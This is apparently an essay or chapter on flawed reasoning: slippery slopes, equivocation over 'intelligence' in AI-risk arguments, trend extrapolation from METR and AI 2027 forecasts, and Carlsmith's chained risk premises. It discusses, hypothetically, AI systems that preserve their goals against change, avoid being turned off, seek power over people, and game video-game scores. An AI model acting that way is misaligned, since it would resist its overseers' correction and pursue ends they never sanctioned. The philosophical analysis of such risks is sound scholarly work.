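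To answer Keown, an opponent has to name a difference and show that it matters. Pointing out that boundaries are often blurred doesn't answer him, because his argument doesn't rely on a blurred boundary. The obvious candidate for the difference is the patient's request. If a doctor needs both the request and the judgement that death would be better, the judgement alone justifies nothing and Keown's argument fails. If the request is only evidence for the judgement, his argument is much stronger.

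When A and B are alike in every relevant way, the argument is sound, but it shows only that we must accept both or reject both. Keown uses it to reject A. Some supporters of cognitive enhancement use the same form to accept B. They argue that since we already improve children's thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, we have no good reason to forbid methods that act directly on the brain. To decide whether to accept or reject both, we need a further reason to be surer about either A or B.

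### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A concept can also stretch without any series of cases, when a word changes its meaning between one premise and the next. Logicians call this equivocation. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find it in the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They reconstruct the argument like this:

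1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent axes on a graph.)
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities extended far beyond the human level. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding the means to any given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

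Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, we would expect the machine to be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, since humans sometimes do and the machine would have far more of it. If it means instrumental intelligence, the machine could be like a chess program that plays better than any human but knows nothing about power stations or people. To endanger humanity, the program would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They think it would be arbitrary to assume that a program able to do this couldn't also consider whether winning at chess is worth endangering humanity.

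Their question is a "no principled distinction" argument, and their critics answer it by offering a distinction. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, grants that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that we can, but he distinguishes considering a new goal from adopting it. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal because switching would mean fewer of them. All of this reasoning serves the goal it already has, so Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

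In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes understanding morality from caring about it. A machine might answer every ethical question correctly and write excellent papers on ethics without any motive to act on its answers. The orthogonality thesis allows this because it separates intelligence from final goals and does not cover moral knowledge.

Häggström concedes that his defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals like the paperclip maker's are possible. He also admits that the paperclip maker would give up its goal if objective moral truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and if whoever knows them must act on them. Dung doubts that we would be safe even then. Philosophers who hold that moral judgements always motivate usually mean that a person who feels no motivation isn't making a genuine moral judgement.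 On that view, a machine could still call killing wrong and then kill everyone, though it wouldn't have sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

The replies answer the charge of equivocation by showing how the argument can keep to one meaning of "intelligence", but they don't show that a superintelligent machine would probably have dangerous goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two claims that the word "orthogonality" can suggest. One is that almost any combination of high intelligence and motivation is possible. The other, much stronger, is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The paperclip example supports only the weaker claim, and anyone who reads it as support for the stronger one has stretched "possible" into "likely". Häggström concludes from this argument only that the risk is above zero.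 He bases his own estimate, roughly 10% over the next hundred years, on reasons he sets out elsewhere.

Critics can stretch words too. One of the two philosophers opened an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, in which a commenter objected that most people who worry about superintelligent AI think it *could* escape human control, but premise 1 is that it *would*. The reply was that the two philosophers had meant "definitely", but that the argument perhaps didn't need it. Another commenter questioned the assumption that a machine that revised its goals would revise them for the better. Humans have general intelligence, and their goals have included proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating whole peoples. Müller and Cannon don't claim that AI is safe. They accept that a badly designed instrumental system could do very great damage, and that they may be wrong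 about the argument.

### From "as if it has a goal" to "at any cost"

"Goal" stretches in much the same way. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20°C. This description is useful because it lets us predict that the heating will come on when somebody opens a window, but it would be a mistake to predict that the thermostat will resist when somebody turns the dial down to 15.

People who discuss AI sometimes move from the modest description to a drastic prediction without noticing how many claims lie between them.

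| Claim about a system | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It behaves as if it had goal G | Its behaviour fits the pattern in the situations observed |
| It will pursue G in new situations | Tests in such situations, or knowledge of the mechanism |
| It will resist changes to G | Evidence that it can foresee a change and acts to prevent it |
| It will defend G at any cost | Evidence that no gain or loss would make it give way |

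Dung uses "goal" in a thin sense, where saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. That is enough for the top row. A commenter in the online discussion complained that people have long confused two claims: that we can *see* any agent as maximising some quantity, and that the agent contains a component that represents the quantity and guides its behaviour. A description of the first kind fits almost anything and gives no reason to expect the system to notice a threat to its goal, let alone fight it.

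Häggström's paperclip maker supports the third row, but only for a machine that compares possible futures and judges them all by its present goal. It also refutes the fourth, because even a perfectly single-minded maximiser defends its goal only as long as doing so serves that goal. In another of his examples, a more powerful AI gives the paperclip maker an ultimatum. If the paperclip maker refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The paperclip maker gives up its goal because agreeing will result in more paperclips.

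A pattern of behaviour can do harm whether or not any wanting lies behind it, so the claim that an AI system doesn't *really* want anything doesn't show that it can't be dangerous. Dung mentions AI systems that found ways to collect points in video games without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. Anyone dealing with such a system needs to know how far the pattern extends, and they can't learn that from a theory of what wanting really is.

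### What moves people's judgement

Corner and colleagues tested what makes slippery slope arguments convincing in two experiments, each with 60 psychology students at Cardiff University. In the first, every student read four short arguments, on identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how likely the last step seemed and how bad it was. In one version of the euthanasia argument, the feared outcome was "medical murder", and doctors would find it hard to write clear guidelines. Other versions replaced the murders with patients who felt their lives were less worthwhile, or replaced the difficulty over guidelines with a report that most patients were unconcerned.

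The students rated how convincing each argument was from 0 to 10. Their ratings were higher when the outcome was likelier and when it was worse (*p* < .001 for both). This is roughly how they should respond if a first step is judged by the harm of the last step, weighted by how much the first step raises the probability of that harm. This rule also implies that probability should matter more when the outcome is worse, but the experiment did not detect that, perhaps because it was too small.

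The purpose of the second experiment was to find a mechanism. The students read about a dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protected status, which the government gave to land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. One group of 15 students learned that an area with 194 species had also qualified, while another group of 15 learned this about an area with 218. Both groups then had to decide about an area with 179 species.

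Of the 15 students who had seen the figure 194, 11 gave the new area protected status, while none of those who had seen 218 did. The remaining 30 students instead rated an argument that protecting the area with 194 (or 218) species would lead to protection for the one with 179. The average rating was 4 when the figure was 194 and 2.6 when it was 218. So students found the slope argument more convincing when it used the figure that had led others to extend the category.

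The simple rule of putting each new case with the nearest one already decided would produce the students' choices. The number 179 is 15 away from 194 and 30 away from 149, so it goes with the protected areas. If 218 replaces 194, the gap on that side grows to 39, so 179 goes with the unprotected ones.

The rule also determines how far a slide could go. Once an area with 179 species qualifies, any area with more than 164 is nearer to it than to the one with 149. If an area with 165 then qualifies, the dividing line drops to 157. Each new decision lowers the line, but it can never pass 149 as long as people remember that the area with 149 species failed. The tolerance premise leaves out this effect of a firmly remembered negative case. The experiment tested only one step, so it doesn't show whether people would still remember that case after twenty.

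People may not notice that a concept has been stretched if the cases they compare it with have also changed. Jefferson retells an example that the philosopher Williams borrowed from Goodman, about the forger van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers became steadily worse. Experts accepted each new one because they compared it with a group of "Vermeers" that included his earlier fakes. When they compared the latest fake only with genuine Vermeers, they could see how bad it was. We can check a stretched concept the same way, by comparing the newest case with the original ones and ignoring those in between.

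According to Jefferson, in one of the further experiments that Corner and colleagues published in 2011, a significant number of participants who had first refused an area protected status changed their minds after learning that a similar area had received it. Participants in another experiment judged slippery slope arguments about the punishment of crimes, and found them more convincing the more alike the first and last steps were. Jefferson cautions that similarity is easy to measure when it depends on a count of species, but not in most moral questions.

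### What listeners infer about the speaker

People also tend to take a slippery slope argument as a sign that the speaker opposes the first step. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, showed 23 people 24 such arguments and asked what they could infer about the speaker's attitude. Participants inferred opposition to the first step in 76.8% of their answers and support for it in only 0.5%.

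Another 45 students judged the probabilities. On average, they gave the bad outcome an 18% chance overall and a 25% chance if the first step went ahead. They understood the argument as a case against the first step even though they thought the outcome unlikely. As with the resident worried about street cameras, an unlikely outcome can still be a reason against the first step if it is bad enough, and these students rated the outcomes 82 out of 100 for badness.

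Haigh and colleagues then varied what readers knew about the speaker. When a character who favoured voluntary euthanasia warned that it would lead to involuntary euthanasia, readers took about 2.2 seconds to get past the warning and found it less persuasive than when the character opposed voluntary euthanasia or had no stated view. In those cases, readers took 1.9 seconds. The result may seem surprising, since a supporter who admits a danger has no obvious motive to exaggerate it. But the stories never explained why a supporter would give this warning, and readers may have thought the character was confused.

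### Who finds slopes convincing

Some people are more inclined than others to believe in slippery slopes in general. Adelman, Verkuyten and colleagues (2021), in *On a slippery slope to intolerance*, developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency and tested it on 5,974 people in six samples. High scorers were less willing to tolerate freedoms for groups other than their own, even after the researchers controlled for other psychological and demographic differences. They also agreed more with real-world slippery slope claims from across the political spectrum.

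Anderson et al. (2025) ran 15 studies on how the tendency relates to politics, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Earlier research gave reasons to expect the tendency to be stronger among conservatives, among liberals, or among extremists on both sides. To keep party loyalty from influencing the results, most of the studies used everyday arguments, such as that eating one cookie today will lead to eating ten tomorrow and then to regaining 15 pounds.

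More conservative participants rated these arguments as more logical in all four countries. The average standardised effect was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.27), so political outlook accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Political extremity had no consistent link with the ratings, and its average effect of −0.04 was too small to distinguish from zero. In Chile, more extreme participants rated the arguments slightly lower. In one American study they rated them higher, which Anderson et al. consider a probable fluke.

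They also collected about 57,000 comments from four political communities on Reddit and had ChatGPT score each from 0 to 2 for slippery slope thinking. Comments averaged 0.47 in the conservative communities and 0.40 in the liberal ones, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than the surveys. Two of the researchers scored 391 of the comments themselves and matched ChatGPT exactly on 67.5%, but corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If ChatGPT tended to score comments on topics that conservatives discuss higher for the same level of slippery slope thinking, that alone could produce so small a gap.

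Two of the experiments help explain why slippery slope arguments appeal to people. In one, some participants read that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. Others read only that if he spends the extra $5, he will soon be broke. Participants rated the longer versions as more logical, although Dan can't be more likely to spend the $20 and go broke than to go broke at all. The middle step makes it easier to imagine how he would go broke. Without that step, the difference between conservatives and liberals also disappeared.

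In the other experiment, the researchers told half the participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Their average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. Conservatives' ratings fell by about one point and liberals' by about a fifth of a point, but the difference between these drops was not statistically significant (*p* = .105), so the pause may have affected both groups equally.

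### From ratings to real slopes

These researchers measured how convincing an argument seemed, or how likely people thought its outcome was, and people can be wrong about both. None of them checked whether a prediction came true. When conservatives rate a slippery slope argument as more logical than liberals do, either group could be closer to the truth. Anderson et al. suggest that slippery slope thinking may make small social changes seem more disastrous than they are, but to show this, they would need to know how disastrous the changes turned out to be.

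Corner and colleagues argue that their students were reasoning sensibly, because they gave weight to both probability and harm. This fairly describes how the students combined the two, but the researchers had written the clues about probability into the stories. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the probability themselves, and if their estimate is wildly wrong, they reach the wrong answer even when they combine it with the harm correctly.

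Researchers could test such forecasts directly by recording them while several towns are considering the same first step, then counting, some years later, how often the last step occurred in the towns that took the first step and in those that didn't. If forecasters had given the last step a 25% chance after the first, it should have occurred in about a quarter of the towns that took the first step. Comparing the two groups would show how much of that the first step had caused, provided the towns were otherwise alike.

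## Extending a trend beyond its data

Extending a measured trend requires a bridging assumption that whatever produced the trend will keep working in the same way. The measurements alone often can't show whether it will. Such a forecast still seems better grounded than a slippery slope forecast, because it continues a trend already in the data instead of relying on guesses about what other people will decide.

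### Doubling, with and without a ceiling

Suppose a pond contains 1 kg of weed, which doubles in weight every week as long as it has plenty of room. If the room never runs out, the growth is exponential, meaning that the weight multiplies by the same factor each week. Now suppose the pond can hold only 1,000 kg, and the growth rate falls in a straight line from its full value in an empty pond to zero in a full one. The weight then follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and after *t* weeks it is

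1,000 × 2^*t* / (999 + 2^*t*) kg.

Biologists have found that such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

| Week | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 kg | Ceiling of 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 999 |

On a logistic curve, the shortfall below pure doubling is almost exactly the share of the ceiling already reached. In the smaller pond, the shortfall is 3% in week five, 51% in week ten and 97% in week fifteen. Someone who can weigh the weed only to within 10% can't detect the ceiling until the pond is about a tenth full, when it is little more than three weeks from being half full.

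Finding the ceiling requires measuring the pond, because a logistic curve fitted to the early weights is too sensitive to measurement error. In week five, a reading of 31 kg implies a ceiling of 1,000 kg, while a reading of 32 kg implies no ceiling at all.

### Twain's river

Mark Twain parodied the careless use of trends in chapter 17 of *Life on the Mississippi* (1883). The Lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years. Extending that rate backward, he reasoned that a million years earlier the river must have been over 1.3 million miles long and stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico. In another 742 years, it would be a mile and three-quarters long, and the cities at its two ends, Cairo, Illinois, and New Orleans, would share a mayor.

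Twain puts the river between those cities at 900 or 1,000 miles. If it lost 242 miles every 176 years, even a 1,000-mile river would shrink to nothing in 727 years, so its length would be negative by his date. The river winds through soft soil in horseshoe bends, and it got shorter because it occasionally breaks through the narrow neck of a bend and abandons the loop. Each cut-off leaves one fewer bend, while the current widens other bends and makes the river longer again. Anyone who knew how the shortening happened would have expected it to stop long before the two cities met.

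### Infinite population by Friday

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, that dated doomsday to Friday, 13 November 2026. World population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Their starting point was that the logistic curve describes creatures that compete for food and space. People can also communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate might rise with its size. The three researchers fitted a formula based on this idea to 24 estimates of past world population, and got

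*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the population in year *t*. Since the exponent is nearly 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7%. It also seemed to be getting more reliable. The researchers calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. World population kept up with the formula for decades afterwards. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, and Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*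 that population was still ahead in 1994.

| Year | Formula | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

When the date passed, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, traces the failure to the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. By 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1% a year, but actual growth was about 1.8%. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than a decade after that only because it had started above it. A forecaster who tracked the growth rate would have seen the trend break long before one who tracked the total.

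The researchers had considered what might slow population growth. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, and it broadly kept pace with the growth that followed. They also calculated that growth would stop if families averaged just over two children, but thought a system of control that achieved this would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The world average has since fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two.

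They defended the forecast by pointing out that it went only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true when measured in years, since 2026 was less than 70 years away and their data covered nearly two thousand. But their explanation depended on the number of people, and the forecast took that number from under 3 billion to infinity. Running the formula backward also gave reason to doubt it. As the researchers themselves noted, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

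### How METR measures AI progress

A widely quoted trend in the AI debate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in programming and research engineering, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

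The name misleads people. A model with a horizon of two hours can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it may finish them in minutes. One of the researchers who devised the measure says in a note from METR (2026) that it does not show how long an AI can work on its own, and that many readers overstate its precision.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The doubling time depends on the starting date used. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The table extends each trend two more years from that point.

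| Models counted | Doubling time | Horizon two years later | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | about 160 hours | 4 |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | about 570 hours | 14 |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | about 3,600 hours | 91 |

All these doubling times come from one organisation and overlapping data, yet the longest forecast is 23 times the shortest. The starting point matters much less, since beginning at 10 hours instead of 12 would lower every forecast by only a sixth.

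The fastest rate is the right one to extrapolate if something changed permanently in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, suggests that the change was temporary. AI companies had begun to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They could increase that use very quickly while it was a small part of their total computing power, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The analysis therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This is more specific than a general remark that no trend lasts forever, because it identifies a cause of the slowdown and when it should take effect.

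A correction to the data can also change a forecast more than it changes the measurements. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Suppose the fix takes 20% off today's figure and nothing off the figure from two years ago. The forecast for two years from now then drops by 36%, because the starting point and the two-year growth factor are both 20% lower. The doubling times in the table date from before this correction, so they are probably somewhat too short.

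METR is also running out of difficult tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025.

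METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If we start from 12 hours in February 2026, the slowest trend in the table predicts about 23 hours by August and the fastest about 50. A good measurement could distinguish between these, but both are above the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. As *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues, several quite different curves fit the same results.

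### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group also published a model of when AI would match the best engineers at any coding task while working faster and more cheaply. The model extended METR's trend, using the stricter measure of 80% success. It gave 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth, and 10% to slower growth.

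In the faster version, AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so *n* doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

This is the same formula as for the rain-swollen river, with different numbers. But here the limit is on time, and the horizon must complete every possible doubling within 45 months.

| Doublings | Months from the start | Horizon |
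|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | about 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | about 134,000 working years |
| No limit | 45 | infinite |

If every doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon after 45 months would be 256 hours. It becomes infinite only because, in the projection, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The curve has the same form as the 1960 population formula, with an exponent of about 6.6 instead of 0.99.

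In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the starting horizon has no effect on the date when the horizon becomes infinite. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity in the same month. The time this takes is the first doubling time divided by the percentage by which each doubling shrinks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. With 15% it takes 30 months, and with 5% it takes 90. The original model treated the 10% as certain. After the horizon becomes infinite, the formula breaks down, and for 2030 it gives a horizon that is a complex number.

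titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data closely. By 2030 one had reached infinity, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters also assumed a ceiling of 2.0 when they fitted a logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They used the curve to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human performance. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, AI scores were already close to it. With an assumed ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The curve influenced the final forecast only informally, but it shows how an assumed ceiling can determine the result.

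In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the forecasters agreed that many different curves fit the data and admitted several mistakes. In one, the model had AI speeding up AI research to 3.06 times its normal speed halfway to the final goal, instead of the 1.87 times they had intended. The corrections they accepted from titotal and another critic, along with a few of their own, moved one forecaster's median date from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of reaching the goal by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

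They did not accept the objection about the nanosecond. They argued that how quickly the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With that change to the original numbers, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection, but it doesn't make the 10% any better supported, and the date still depends on that figure.

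They also gave two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth in general. First, an AI that is better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If AI ever gets there, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential curve. Second, long tasks rely heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI good enough at these for a 1,000-year task would need to learn little more for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

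In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland gives a 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the difficulty for the first argument that METR's human times come from people who completed the task. If one person in 10,000 can do something in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time falls short of a one-hour horizon on them, even though it is much better than most people.

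Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, that doesn't establish when. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. He chose the shape partly by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, and partly by checking the result against past data. The check against past data is weak because so many curves pass it. The commentary *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past, and that a forecaster with a good theory can reasonably tolerate some mismatch. But the forecaster then needs a theory that predicts the date, and this one predicts only the direction of the trend.

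The late part of the curve has the least evidence behind it, even though it needs the most. With the original numbers, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company would normally need longer than that to train a new AI model. AI might speed up its own development enough to make this possible, but the forecasting model already included that effect separately.

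### Growth that people underestimate

People who distrust forecasts of explosive growth often make the opposite mistake and expect too little. The smaller pond contains 31 kg of weed in week five and is 97% full ten weeks later. In week five, a sceptic might note that the weed has gained 30 kg in five weeks, or 6 kg a week, and conclude that the pond won't be full for another 161 weeks. The sceptic is right that there is a ceiling, but badly underestimates how much the weed will grow in the next ten weeks.

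Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to continue rapidly growing number series by intuition. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the last, and the number five steps later is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

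A warning can work better when the subject is familiar. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, found that Americans tended to think of the early spread of the coronavirus as linear. Participants told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing. In both studies, though, the researchers compared people's answers with growth that did continue, or that they had defined as continuing. Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth therefore doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular trend will stay exponential.

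AI has several times progressed faster than professional forecasters expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

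That same July, the best AI scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the organisers had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't account for most of the rise.

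AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle-like environments that people can solve without instructions, also rose sharply in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September under standard conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with software that helped it manage its memory, but the lower figure is the fair comparison with the March score.

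Scores on such tests can't exceed 100%, so at best they follow something like a logistic curve. A low score on that curve is a poor guide to how long the remaining progress will take. The weed in the smaller pond takes seven weeks to reach 11% of the ceiling, but only six more to reach 89%. A near-perfect score shows that AI has mastered the test, but it may not show how well AI does elsewhere.

Even METR's original trend turned out to be too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of an hour. At the trend's doubling time of 196.5 days, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about three and a half hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

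These cases are not a fair sample, because a test that AI suddenly masters gets more attention than one on which it improves slowly. They do refute the claim that forecasts of fast progress are always exaggerated. But neither these cases nor a list of past false alarms can show whether the next such forecast will be right.

### When it is reasonable to continue a trend

A forecaster can reasonably extend a trend if she knows what causes it, those causes are holding steady or growing, and any limit is far away. The spreading of the Atlantic floor met these conditions. Twain's extrapolation about the river failed the first, since anyone who understood cut-offs would have known that they couldn't continue until no river was left. The population trend had a plausible cause, but the forecast required families to keep having many children, and from the 1960s they had fewer.

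AI improves partly because companies train models with more computing power each year and find more efficient ways to use it. Researchers combine the two into a single quantity, effective compute, and Lifland's model ties the time horizon to this quantity instead of the calendar. This is an improvement because it makes the assumption about inputs explicit. If companies stop increasing their spending, the model predicts slower progress, whereas a line drawn through dates would continue at the same rate.

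Lifland expects growth in the inputs to slow within a few years unless AI has automated much of AI research by then. He says companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips at the present rate, and he thinks Anthropic has been roughly tripling its research staff, which it can't keep doing into the 2030s. If AI does take over much of the research, the inputs could instead grow faster. Alexander raises a similar possibility about the 1960 formula. Population growth once meant more people with new ideas, and AI might restart that process by turning money into researchers. These trends could therefore speed up or slow down, whereas the only force acting against growth in the pond is lack of room.

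Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 88.6 days at the present growth of effective compute. If that growth halved, each doubling would take 177 days, and after two years the horizon would be about 210 hours instead of 3,600. That is a much larger change than any of METR's corrections has made.

Nobody knows where the limit on AI's abilities lies. METR's tasks stop being informative at around 16 hours, but that is a limit of the test, and abilities could keep growing beyond it. Forecasts for the next few months can rest mainly on recent measurements, since inputs rarely change much in that time. For a forecast two years ahead, a company's plans for buying chips may be more informative than another point on METR's chart.

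## Long chains of reasoning and tiny chances of vast loss

A forecast that extends a trend depends mainly on the assumption that the trend will continue. Many forecasts about AI depend on several different things happening in turn, so small doubts about each one add up. If a prediction requires ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A listener who finds every step convincing may well accept the conclusion, although it is more likely to be false than true.

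### What the earlier steps reveal about the later ones

People who multiply the probabilities of a series of steps often forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an expedition must cross three mountain passes in winter. Half of all winters are mild, with each pass open 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each pass open only 10% of the time. Over many winters, each pass is open half the time, so a planner might multiply three 50% chances and give the expedition a 12.5% chance of getting through.

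The first pass has a 50% chance of being open. If it is open, the winter is probably mild, so the chance that the second is open rises to 82%. If both are open, the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying these gives the correct chance that all three are open, 36.5%, which is almost three times the planner's figure.

One step's success can also make the others less likely to succeed. If a single snowplough serves all three passes, an open first pass may mean that the crew has neglected the others, so 12.5% could be too high.

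### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known calculation of this kind in the AI debate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while he was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He thought such systems might seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and he estimated the chance that this would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070.

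| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
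| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

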